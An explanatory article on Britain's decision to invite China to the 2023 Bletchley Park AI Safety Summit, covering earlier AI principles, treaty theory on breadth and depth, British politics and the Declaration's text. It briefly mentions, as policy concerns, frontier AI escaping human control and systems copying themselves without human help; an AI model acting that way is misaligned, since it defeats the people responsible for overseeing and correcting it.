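# China's invitation to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and its consequences

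## International AI rule-making before the summit

The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was the first international summit on the safety of frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of their day. Britain invited China, although Japan, the United States and the European Union had reservations and many Conservative MPs objected. On the first day, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in agreeing to the Bletchley Declaration, which affirmed the risks of AI and promised cooperation in identifying and reducing them. On the second day, some governments and AI companies reached a non-binding understanding on testing models for safety, but China was not part of it. China was also not a founding member of the International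 Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in San Francisco in November 2024.

The case for inviting China was that an agreement on a dangerous technology is worth little if a leading developer of that technology stays out. The case against was that a meeting that included China could agree only on generalities, and that allies would speak less freely there. Both arguments rest on older ideas about how international agreements work. When Britain announced the summit in June 2023, several bodies had already written principles for AI.

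### Who was writing the principles

On 22 May 2019, the 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), mostly rich market democracies, adopted a set of AI principles together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD (2019) presented them as the first intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI, meant to keep AI systems robust, safe, fair and trustworthy. China is not among the 42 countries that Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists as backing them. The principles are not legally binding. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a legal tracker, an OECD recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to try to carry out.

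A month later, in June 2019, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies met in Osaka and welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). As a G20 member, China thereby accepted a text derived from one it had not adopted. China also belongs to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which issued a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes that recommendation as a set of ethical principles for the whole life cycle of an AI system. According to *AI Diplomacy*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in March 2024, with China and all the G7 countries among its 123 co-sponsors.

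In May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, the leaders of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada) met in Hiroshima. They agreed to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a forum on how to govern generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The Government of Japan, which held the G7 presidency, describes the aim as inclusive global governance that would keep the benefits of advanced AI while limiting its risks. China had no seat in the forum or in the Trade and Technology Council, through which the European Union and the United States announced work on an AI code of conduct at about the time Britain announced its summit. Two analysts noted in *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, a commentary published by the London defence institute RUSI, that Britain was outside the council too. They suspected that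 the summit was partly a way for Britain to avoid looking like a bystander.

China had joined the G20 and UNESCO texts but had no part in the work of the OECD or the G7. Those two texts dated from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and dealt with AI in general. The only body in the list that governments had created for generative AI did not include China.

### Clubs and universal forums

Here, a club is a group of states that chooses its own members, usually by shared values or capability, such as the G7 or the OECD. The G20 is also a club, but it selects members by economic weight, which is why it includes China. A universal forum is a body open to every state, most importantly the United Nations.

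Supporters of rule-making in a club usually argue that governments that already agree on much can settle a text quickly, put more specific duties into it, and share information they would keep from a rival. Those who prefer a universal forum usually argue that the risks of AI cross borders, that a rule excluding a capable state does not govern that state's models, and that governments with no say in a rule have little reason to follow it.

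The Hiroshima AI Process supports the argument that a club can move quickly, since it produced a full framework within seven months. It is weaker evidence that a club can reach deeper agreement, because even seven allies needed some vague language. According to the Government of Japan's account, the drafters kept some of the wording abstract so that people with different perspectives could agree to it, including in the code of conduct for developers that the G7 released on 30 October 2023. The club also widened in May 2024, when Japan launched a Friends Group for other countries that endorse the spirit of the process, some of them in the Global South.

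### Breadth against depth

The dispute over clubs and universal forums reflects a more general claim that an international agreement can gain breadth only by losing depth, and vice versa, because each reluctant member reduces what the whole group can promise. Breadth means how many states take part and how different they are from one another, and depth means how far the agreement makes them do what they would not have done without it.

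This sense of depth comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). The paper argued that states may keep most of their treaties, even without punishment, because they sign easy ones. It was a reply to scholars who had concluded from the high rate of compliance that enforcement hardly matters. The paper gave the example of a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but can still play with few mistakes if it switches to simpler music. A good record of compliance therefore reveals little unless one knows how much the treaty required.

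Their model of a tariff treaty shows why more demanding agreements are harder to sustain. Two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more in the short run if it cheats while the other complies. The threat that the other side will raise its tariffs again for a time deters cheating. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. A cut of 5 per cent requires the threat of two periods of punishment. Even with a threat of permanent punishment, the two states can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent.

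Downs and colleagues suggested admitting only states that will seldom be tempted to cheat. The members can then set and enforce a stricter standard, which may be worth more than whatever the excluded states would have contributed. The researchers wrote that they did not know whether this trade-off is real.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) examined standards for admission and the order in which states join, and argued that large agreements that start small tend to become deeper than those that start large. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with an example of eleven states that share a body of water, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. Members vote on a single limit, and the middle member's preference wins.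 If all eleven join, they adopt the sixth state's preferred limit, but if only the five that want the least pollution join, they adopt the third state's, which is much stricter. By this reasoning, an agreement should begin with the most committed states and admit others as they become willing.

Invented figures can show how this applies to AI. Suppose three governments would accept safety tests on at most 80, 60 and 20 per cent of the new models their companies release. A uniform rule for all three could cover only 20 per cent, because the third government would not sign anything higher. A uniform rule for the first two could cover 60 per cent. If each government could set its own level, they would commit to 80, 60 and 20 per cent respectively.

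| Agreement (illustration) | First government | Second government | Third government | Models tested, if each country releases 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule for three | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60 |
| Uniform rule for two | 60% | 60% | no commitment | 120 |
| Separate levels for three | 80% | 60% | 20% | 160 |

The totals include only the testing that governments have promised, and they may overstate the third government's contribution. If it would have tested 20 per cent of its models anyway, its signature adds another country to the agreement but no extra testing. The uniform rule for three governments, however, may be less bad than it looks. Under a treaty minimum of 20 per cent, the first government can still test 80 per cent at home, unless its companies persuade it that they cannot bear a burden their foreign rivals escape.

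Gilligan's reply to Downs and colleagues focuses on the last row of the table. He argues that the trade-off follows from the assumption that all members must adopt an identical policy, which many real treaties do not require. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, gave each member its own limit on greenhouse gases. If two states are keen to clean up a shared lake and a third is not, the third state's entry need not make the other two pollute more, because it gains nothing from their pollution and only wants to keep its own. An agreement with strict limits for the first two and a loose one for the third leaves all three better off, as long as the third state's limit is below what it emits now.

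He also claims that a reluctant member can make the others do more. In his model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate pollution limit for each member, and the others accept or refuse. If another state joins and cuts its pollution even a little, everybody else gains. The other members then get more than they needed to sign, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts.

His numerical example has five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2, although the fifth state still emits 1.34. A treaty that excludes the fifth state reduces the total only to about 3.5, partly because that state still emits two units and partly because three of the four members cut less than they did in the larger treaty.

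Gilligan's argument may apply to only some kinds of AI cooperation, and he does not claim that his set-up is general. He assumes that the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts it, so no state can stay out and benefit from the others' efforts. In his own example, the fifth state would be better off outside. He also accepts that the trade-off is real where the aim is a single policy, such as a common currency. Some AI cooperation is similar. A joint declaration has one text, which can go no further than its least willing signatory allows. Sharing secrets raises the same problem, and this matters more for safety testing. If governments exchange test results in one meeting, including the weaknesses they have found, everyone present learns them, and no government can set a separate level of disclosure for one participant. National rules on testing are closer to Gilligan's lake,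 since each government can be as strict as it likes. How much including China would limit cooperation would then depend on what the states were trying to do together.

Later research does not support a simple trade-off between participation and depth. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the idea "too simple and probably misleading", because an agreement may be deep in one dimension and shallow in another. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups negotiating a first trade agreement want such different things that they settle for a shallower one. They expect this problem to be absent from follow-up agreements. If AI resembles trade in this respect, a first summit with many participants was likely to produce a shallow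 text. That resemblance is far from certain, since all this research concerns tariffs, pollution and similar subjects.

The AI principles of 2019 are a poor test of whether including China weakens international agreements. China joined when the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, with little visible loss of substance, but the OECD version contained no enforceable commitments, so there was little to lose.

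### China and the West in 2023

China was widely considered the second AI power. *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology at George Washington University, who counted China and the United States as the two major players in developing some frontier models. But China was a distant second in the systems that most worried the summit's organisers. The RUSI commentary reports an estimate that Chinese language models were two to three years behind American ones. Ding said that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Baidu's chatbot, ErnieBot, even in Chinese. Chinese companies were, however, among the world's leaders in computer vision, which the state uses for surveillance. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

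In the summer of 2023, China became the first country to regulate generative AI. Its rules cover discrimination, intellectual property and personal data, which are also Western concerns. They also require generated content to "adhere to core socialist values" and services that can sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment. Chinese and British officials could therefore mean partly different things by "safe AI".

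The United States was meanwhile trying to slow China's progress in AI. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced chips, which companies need in large numbers to train frontier models. On 17 October 2023, two weeks before the summit, the Department of Commerce tightened the rules on the sale and resale of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of violating the principles of competition and of a market economy. On 18 October President Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures".

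The controls were part of an American strategy, as Henshall describes it, to keep advanced AI for allies, restrict rivals and coordinate through smaller groups such as the G7. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubted that this would be enough in the long run. He pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on despite their bad relations. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more pessimistic. He said American diplomats had tried to keep shared problems such as climate and space debris separate from the wider rivalry, but believed that China kept subordinating those problems to it. Trager's example shows that rivals can reach a narrow agreement, but Drexel's point concerns trust, and in 2023 neither the United States nor China was very willing to rely on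 the other's word or share sensitive information with it.

British policy treated China as a security threat but allowed for cooperation. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, quotes the Integrated Review Refresh, the government's 2023 statement of foreign and security policy, which called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". Britain had already kept China's Huawei out of its 5G networks, and in 2022 the heads of the British and American security services had appeared together in public for the first time to warn about China's growing technical capabilities. Chatham House also observed an underlying expectation that Britain would move closer to the American approach. But the Refresh allowed for "open, constructive and predictable relations", depending on the choices China made, and Chatham House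 judged the invitation to Bletchley consistent with that policy.

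## How Britain came to invite China, June to October 2023

### A summit for like-minded countries

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023 during a visit to Washington. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, said the summit would bring together "key countries", technology companies and researchers, but gave no guest list. Its wording suggested a meeting of friendly countries. It said Sunak would stress in Washington that "likeminded allies and companies" should develop a framework for safe AI, and that the summit would build on recent talks in the G7 and the OECD, to which China does not belong. It mentioned China only as one of the two countries ahead of Britain in AI.

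Downing Street said only that it planned to invite like-minded countries, meaning states that it thinks share Britain's values and security interests. *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (Devlin, 2023) reported on 8 June that this seemed to rule out China, and that two senior Conservatives wanted it to attend. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, compared AI with nuclear power and called for "total buy-in from the start", because borders would not contain the danger. Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, wanted to understand China's capabilities better and to seek global standards. Though he wanted China at the summit, Ellwood called it the biggest geopolitical threat of the century, according to *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* (Heren, 2023).

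Sunak kept to the narrower plan for at least another month. On 4 July he told the Liaison Committee, in which the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister, that the world was "a long way" from an AI alliance that included China and Russia, according to LBC's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says* (2023). A member had asked whether the summit would be open to all nations, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to The Independent's fuller version of the story, Sunak answered that he would bring together people who thought about AI "in a similar way", since AI "doesn't respect national borders". In October he gave almost the same reason for inviting China. That reason evidently did not determine who was invited, since allies can also discuss a cross-border problem among themselves.

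### The envoys and the allies

On 10 August Sunak named two representatives to prepare the summit. Matt Clifford was a technology investor who also chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds research, and Jonathan Black was a former senior diplomat. Akin's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a law firm's bulletin of the same day, listed China's participation among the open questions, along with the date, the guest list and the summit's intended results. Two weeks later the government announced the place and the month in *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023).

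By then, three allies were reportedly resisting China's attendance. Japan's objection is the best documented. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, relayed a report by the Japanese business daily Nikkei, which cited Japanese and British government sources. According to that report, Japan had told Britain that it would not support inviting China, because it was too early to bring China into top-level discussions before the G7 had reached some consensus on AI. Nikkei also mentioned proposals for separate meetings, including one limited to G7 leaders.

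In this account, Japan was therefore objecting to the order of events and did not rule out talks with China later. Its position resembles Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument for starting with a small group. Japan also had its own interests to protect, because it hoped to play the leading part in the Hiroshima AI Process. Cui Hongjian, of the China Institute of International Studies, told Global Times that Tokyo wanted to be the only Asian country in the discussion. That is a guess about motives from an unfriendly source, but a larger summit in Britain could have drawn attention away from the Hiroshima process.

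The evidence about the United States and the European Union is much thinner. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a short summary of a news report, lists both alongside Japan as resisting China's involvement. Air Street Press, the publication of a London investor in AI companies, wrote at the time that China would probably attend "in some capacity" over the objections of all three. Neither account quotes an American or European official or explains their resistance. The American resistance may have followed from Washington's general policy of keeping advanced AI among allies, but this is only an inference. The United States did not boycott the summit. In October the White House announced that Vice-President Kamala Harris would attend, as Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*.

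According to Sumability, the British government wanted a broad summit but had to find a way to include China without upsetting its main allies. One option was to limit China to policy discussions and keep it out of the central diplomatic events. Britain eventually chose a similar plan, which admitted China to only part of the summit.

It is unclear exactly when the government changed its mind. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a technology podcast and newsletter, Matt Clifford recalled that the government decided "early on" to invite China and that senior politicians said so in public. This does not fit what Sunak told MPs in July, but Clifford worked on the summit for only about ten weeks, so he may have meant early in his own time there.

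### The invitation

On 30 August, James Cleverly became the first British foreign secretary to visit Beijing in five years. He argued there that isolating China would be a mistake. His reasons, according to the Reuters report in VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, were that China had the world's second-largest economy and that Britain needed its help with problems such as climate change and economic instability. The AI summit fitted this policy, which predated the summit and covered more than AI.

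A few weeks later the public learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher said he was completely innocent, and China described the claims as a "witch-hunt". At the G20 summit in India, Sunak told the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, that interference in British democracy was unacceptable. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to officially label China a threat, and Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, warned of a possible "espionage cell" in Westminster. Heren also reports that Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, backed a constructive relationship with China and that Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, warned against breaking ties.

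Chinese state media, meanwhile, complained that Britain had not gone far enough. China Daily's editorial of 18 September, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), blamed "anti-China forces" in London for spoiling the goodwill from Cleverly's visit. Sunak was under pressure both from critics at home who thought any invitation too generous and from Beijing's newspapers, which found a partial one insulting.

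Cleverly confirmed the invitation the next day. He said the government could not protect the British public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the field. He also repeated the government's policy on China, which was to protect British institutions and infrastructure, align with partners, and engage where it served the national interest. Downing Street would not say whether the invitation was to President Xi Jinping himself and left Beijing to choose whom to send.

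Reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded. *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023) reports that Sunak's spokesman called China an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and said Britain should engage with it only when this was in the interest of the British public. He did not call China like-minded. The government had stopped requiring shared values for entry to the whole summit, and was instead asking whether a country's presence served British interests.

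An MP asked in a written question that day what assessment the science and technology department had made of the invitation's effect on national security. The department replied four weeks later, in UK Parliament's *China* (2023), by restating Cleverly's argument and saying it had "determined that it is in our national interest" to invite China. The reply did not describe any assessment. The government may well have made one in private, but the public could not check it.

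In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, called for "a new form of multilateralism" to deal with AI, mainly because some technology companies now had as much influence as countries (Dowden, 2023, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*). He did not mention China there, but he defended the invitation in an interview with the Financial Times at the same gathering, saying he did not think there could be "meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China". He added that he was "totally clear" about the implications for national security and that the government was still working out what part China would play.

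### The events of 26 October

Dowden told BBC radio on the morning of 26 October, a week before the summit, that China had accepted the invitation. "We do expect them to come," he said, although ministers would wait to see who turned up (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023).

Sunak spoke later that day at the Royal Society in London. He said that AI might make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, help terrorists and criminals and, in the most unlikely and extreme case, escape human control altogether. He did not want people to lose sleep over this, since some experts thought it would never happen. But the developers themselves were warning of the danger, and governments had a duty to act. In the published text, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, announced an AI safety institute, a state-backed body to test advanced models, and then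 turned to the summit with the words "AI does not respect borders." He went on:

> And yes – we've invited China.

He acknowledged that some people would have excluded China, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. Inviting China may not have been easy, he said, but it was right. He wanted the summit to produce the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks, because countries could not hope to deal with them together without a shared understanding of them.

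Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, published a letter the same day asking him to withdraw the invitation. She had been preparing to label China a threat when she lost office in 2022, whereas Sunak preferred to call it a challenge. She wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" that Britain would welcome representatives of a state that had used technology to oppress millions of people. *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, in the London business newspaper City A.M., reports her main arguments. She said that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", and that no reasonable person expected it to abide by anything agreed at such a summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law". She also argued that the reasoning that had kept Huawei out of Britain's 5G networks should have guided the guest list. Chatham House noted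 that she urged Sunak to work with allies instead. Downing Street answered that its position had not changed.

Even then Sunak told reporters, "I can't say with 100% certainty that China will be there," according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023). Chatham House thought Beijing was keeping open the option of withdrawing late, particularly after the latest American controls on AI chips. On the eve of the summit, The National (2023) reported that China was expected to send Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, with people from the foreign ministry, companies and universities.

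### Why ministers wanted China there

Anu Bradford, a scholar of technology regulation, described the invitation in September as the biggest decision facing the British organisers. Bradford (2023) presented it as a choice between inviting China and holding a more exclusive meeting for the G7 and other countries that wanted liberal democracy to be the foundation of digital society. British ministers never set out their reasons for inviting China in one place, but their statements add up to a short argument:

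- The gravest risks of frontier AI cross borders.
- China is one of the few countries that can build frontier AI, or soon will be.
- A safety regime without China therefore leaves a gap that endangers everyone, including the countries inside the regime.

Few people on either side disputed that the risks cross borders. The department's written answer mentioned biological and cyber attacks, and an attacker could carry out either with a model built in another country. A British rule cannot stop someone abroad from using a badly protected foreign system against British targets.

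Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, called China "the second-largest AI power on Earth" in UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023). But China's language models lagged well behind American ones, so in 2023 the most dangerous models were likely to come from elsewhere. The argument for inviting China because of its abilities was therefore mainly about the future. Garfinkel and Heim made this argument in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a report on a workshop at GovAI, a British research organisation that studies the governance of AI. They ranked China third among AI powers, but expected export controls on chips only to delay its ability to build high-risk models. If China then failed to adopt responsible policies, they argued, it could threaten the security of all other states.

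Camrose told UKTN that leaving China out could produce a "bipolar world" in approaches to frontier risk, which would put everyone at much greater risk. In a second interview, closer to the summit, he said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that the world could not have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for everybody else. He did not explain why two methods would be unsafe, and two countries can keep their power stations safe under different codes. His worry makes more sense if one side would relax its standards to keep up with a laxer rival, or if one side's dangerous models can harm the other.

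The argument shows only that a complete safety regime would eventually need China, which is less than ministers sometimes implied. The Japanese government could have accepted every step of it and still asked Britain to wait until the G7 had agreed. Closing a gap in safety would also require Chinese companies and officials to change what they do, not just attend a meeting. Sunak more carefully spoke of "at least trying" to engage China. An attempt can be worth making even if it will probably fail, as long as little is lost by trying.

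The workshop's participants offered better reasons for not waiting. Other venues were likely either to exclude China or, like the UN, to struggle to make progress, so Britain's summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks. Several participants also thought that China would more readily adopt rules it had helped to write, and that its AI policy could still be influenced, but not for long. China had already shown some interest, with a number of prominent Chinese academics signing a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

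Clifford gave a similar account after the summit, although he stressed China's relative weakness more than how easily its policy could be shaped. He told ChinaTalk that a discussion of AI governance would not have been "credible" unless Britain had at least invited China. When he went to Beijing during the preparations, he found he was "pushing on an open door", with both officials and companies wanting to talk. China was keen for its academics and some of its companies to attend. He thought the timing had helped, because in 2023 China felt far behind and the export controls seemed to be working. He doubted that Britain would have obtained even a modest text if the meeting had taken place in May 2024, after the Chinese industry had regained its confidence. He also said the organisers had always expected the global part of the agreement to be thin, but hoped that getting some shared language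 into writing would help later, when the balance of power might be less favourable.

These recollections are useful evidence of what the organisers were thinking, but weaker evidence that the window was really closing. Nobody can know how the talks would have gone six months later, and Clifford had an incentive to believe that his work was well timed. Some outside observers came to agree with the decision to invite China. A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, called it "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

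### What the critics said, and the replies

Truss's charge that China would not keep its promises had some evidence behind it. Air Street Press said China was still violating many of the market-opening commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. No minister answered that China could be trusted. The best reply is that the summit agreement required little trust. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clifford told MPs a week after the summit that the agreed document was not a treaty and created no formal obligations. If China ignored it, Britain would not be exposed, as it might be if a rival secretly broke an arms treaty. But the lack of obligations also made China's signature less valuable. Even if Truss was wrong about the danger of a broken promise, she may have been right that the promise would change little.

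Her point about state control also had support from Air Street Press. It listed Chinese rules that require AI services to follow the "correct political direction", and quoted Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, who considered control of information the overriding aim of China's early rules on algorithms. It also cited China's use of AI to repress the Uighurs in Xinjiang, and concluded that Beijing would not be an honest partner on safety.

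Ministers accepted much of Truss's description but not her conclusion. Dowden told the Financial Times that there would be obvious differences with countries that had "less liberal democratic models", but that these should not prevent engagement. Clifford told the committee that Chinese rules for AI companies were much stricter than Western ones, partly because a state without free speech has to lock down its models. But in Beijing he had heard researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI talk about familiar dangers, such as systems that could copy themselves without human help, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him for ChinaTalk, was less impressed, because he thought this Chinese discussion had largely grown out of the Western one. Researchers using similar terms also does not mean that their governments have similar policies. Still,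 a government can use AI to watch its citizens and also want to keep terrorists from using it to make a weapon. Truss's argument is therefore a good reason not to negotiate with China about surveillance or censorship, but a weaker reason not to discuss biological weapons.

Duncan Smith's complaint was about legitimacy. He found the invitation "astonishing", said that the government's policy "smells of appeasement", and thought that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Chinese state media did make use of the invitation. On 31 October the Global Times published *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023). Britain had given Beijing some prestige, although the Chinese observers in the same article doubted that the summit would achieve anything substantial. The government answered that it would talk to China only where this served British interests.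 In effect, it claimed that Britain would get something worth more than the prestige it gave, without denying that it gave any. Duncan Smith's objection also applies to almost any meeting with Chinese ministers, including those on climate change.

A related fear was that China would use its place to push for rules that suited its own model. Air Street Press gave the example of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards. China had promoted a new internet protocol there that would let network operators read and block what people sent. According to the same article, it had also made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove that they had voted as instructed. But Air Street Press acknowledged that democracies had worked together to block many of these efforts. The example shows that China is a difficult member of a technical body,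 but that membership does not give it control. At Bletchley it would be one voice among many, and was more likely to weaken a text by withholding consent than to impose its own.

The spying case increased fears of espionage, and MI5, the domestic security service, added to them by warning that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, according to the South China Morning Post. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had long wanted a tougher policy towards Beijing, said China might use the summit to "see what everyone is up to" and then do its own thing. He supported the invitation anyway, because he did not want to shut China out of the conversation before it had started and hoped that it might change. Like Ellwood, he distrusted Beijing but wanted it to attend, so the Conservative dispute was not simply between those who distrusted China and those who did not.

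Camrose gave the most specific reply of any minister to this fear, telling City A.M. that the summit would deal with safety and "absolutely not" with AI innovations or ways of advancing the technology, which Britain would share only with its allies. This distinction works well for general statements of risk. A Chinese official who hears that a future model might help someone make a pathogen learns only what is already in published papers. The distinction works less well as the discussion becomes more technical. Clifford told MPs that companies could not properly test their models for threats to national security, because they lacked knowledge of the most extreme cyber and biological dangers. A government that runs such tests has to draw on that knowledge, and its results may reveal what the testers know, so at that level Camrose's distinction no longer settles what Britain could share with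 China.

China's presence could also do harm without any spying. One participant in the GovAI workshop opposed the invitation. Garfinkel and Heim wrote that other governments might be less keen to come, the meeting might produce more disagreement, and people might speak less freely with Chinese officials in the room. They thought smaller side meetings would partly solve the problem, as long as serious talk could also happen there.

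That left Japan's objection, which Air Street Press had made independently. It argued that bringing in an adversary with a clear philosophy of its own was reckless when experts in the democracies could not yet agree on what they wanted to govern. The workshop's reply was that China would resist rules that others had finished without it. Both claims are plausible, but in 2023 nobody had tested either on AI. The British timetable partly met Japan's condition, because the G7 had released its code of conduct two days before the summit opened.

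## What China agreed to on 1 November 2023

### The text of the Declaration

The first three paragraphs of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) resemble the AI principles of 2019. The countries affirmed that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and listed familiar concerns such as fairness, privacy, transparency and human rights. The new material begins in the fourth paragraph, which deals with frontier AI.

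The countries defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They included foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and adapt to many uses, and narrower systems with harmful abilities. A program built only to design proteins might be one such narrower system. The definition sets no threshold for computing power or test scores, so whether a model counts as frontier depends on how it compares with the most advanced models.

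If Chinese language models were as far behind American ones as the RUSI commentary reported, few or none of them met the definition of frontier AI in November 2023. The countries agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which at that time fell almost entirely on American companies and their laboratories abroad. It would apply to Chinese companies only if they caught up. China was mostly agreeing to statements about other countries' models, which required little of it.

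The countries then described two sources of danger: deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend, and a control problem arises when a system does something else and people cannot easily stop it. The countries were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and disinformation that frontier AI could amplify. They agreed that the danger comes partly from nobody fully understanding what the models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. The strongest sentence in the text refers to a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or unintentional. The countries did not estimate how likely this was, and they did not mention human extinction or military uses of AI.

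They also agreed on a two-part agenda. First, they would work together to identify the risks that worried all of them and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, which they would update as the models improved. Second, they would build "respective risk-based policies" at home, including more transparency from private developers, better ways to evaluate models, tools for safety testing, and public bodies with the necessary technical skill. This second part resembles Gilligan's pollution treaty in that each government can go as far as it likes, but his treaty gives each state a written limit, whereas the Declaration sets no level for any of them.

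### What the Declaration commits states to

The Bletchley Declaration qualifies almost every promise that might have required action. "As appropriate" occurs three times and "where appropriate" twice, and two passages allow for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The clearest example is the sentence on frontier risks, in which the countries resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The promise to study the risks together is unqualified, but each government can decide whether any action is appropriate.

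The countries mostly affirm, recognise, welcome, encourage and resolve, which are the verbs of a political statement. No sentence requires a government to do a particular thing by a particular date, and the only timetable is the hope of meeting again in 2024. Nobody has the job of checking what governments do. The word "monitor" appears once, where the countries encourage developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities. China and Britain could therefore both keep their word without changing any of their policies, which is the kind of easy compliance that Downs and colleagues describe.

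British ministers described the result in stronger language. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said on 2 November that the statement was "signed by every single nation represented" there. He said that some people had told Britain not to invite China and others had said it could never get an agreement with China, and that "both were wrong". The official text has no signatures. It ends with a list headed "The countries represented were", and a copy of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) dated 1 November has the word "Agreement" above that list. "Signed" makes the Declaration sound more like a treaty than it is, though signatures would have mattered little in law because they would not have created obligations that the text does not contain.

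"Every single nation" may also be slightly wrong. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists New Zealand among the participating governments, but New Zealand was not on the Declaration's original list and joined only on 23 October 2024. The Japanese list is not fully reliable, since it leaves out Chile.

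The lack of obligations disappointed some people at once. The opposition Labour Party wanted binding regulation instead of voluntary arrangements, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak*. Ivana Bartoletti, chief privacy officer at the Indian technology company Wipro, approved of the plan for a shared scientific understanding but hoped that the next summit would give the commitments "real teeth", NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI amid tech clash* (2023) reported. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, defended a more modest achievement, telling reporters that countries now agreed for the first time to look at frontier risk "not just independently but collectively", according to NDTV. That fairly describes the first half of the agenda, though agreeing to look at a risk together falls short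 of agreeing to reduce it.

The countries resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", a promise that became more important later. Before the summit, Chatham House had thought Britain was probably inviting China to join a new global AI research body, and considered such a body a significant step if it materialised. The Declaration did not create one. It gives the network no members, budget, secretariat or starting date, and does not guarantee a place to every country on the list. It also does not oblige anyone to share test results or give foreign researchers access to a model.

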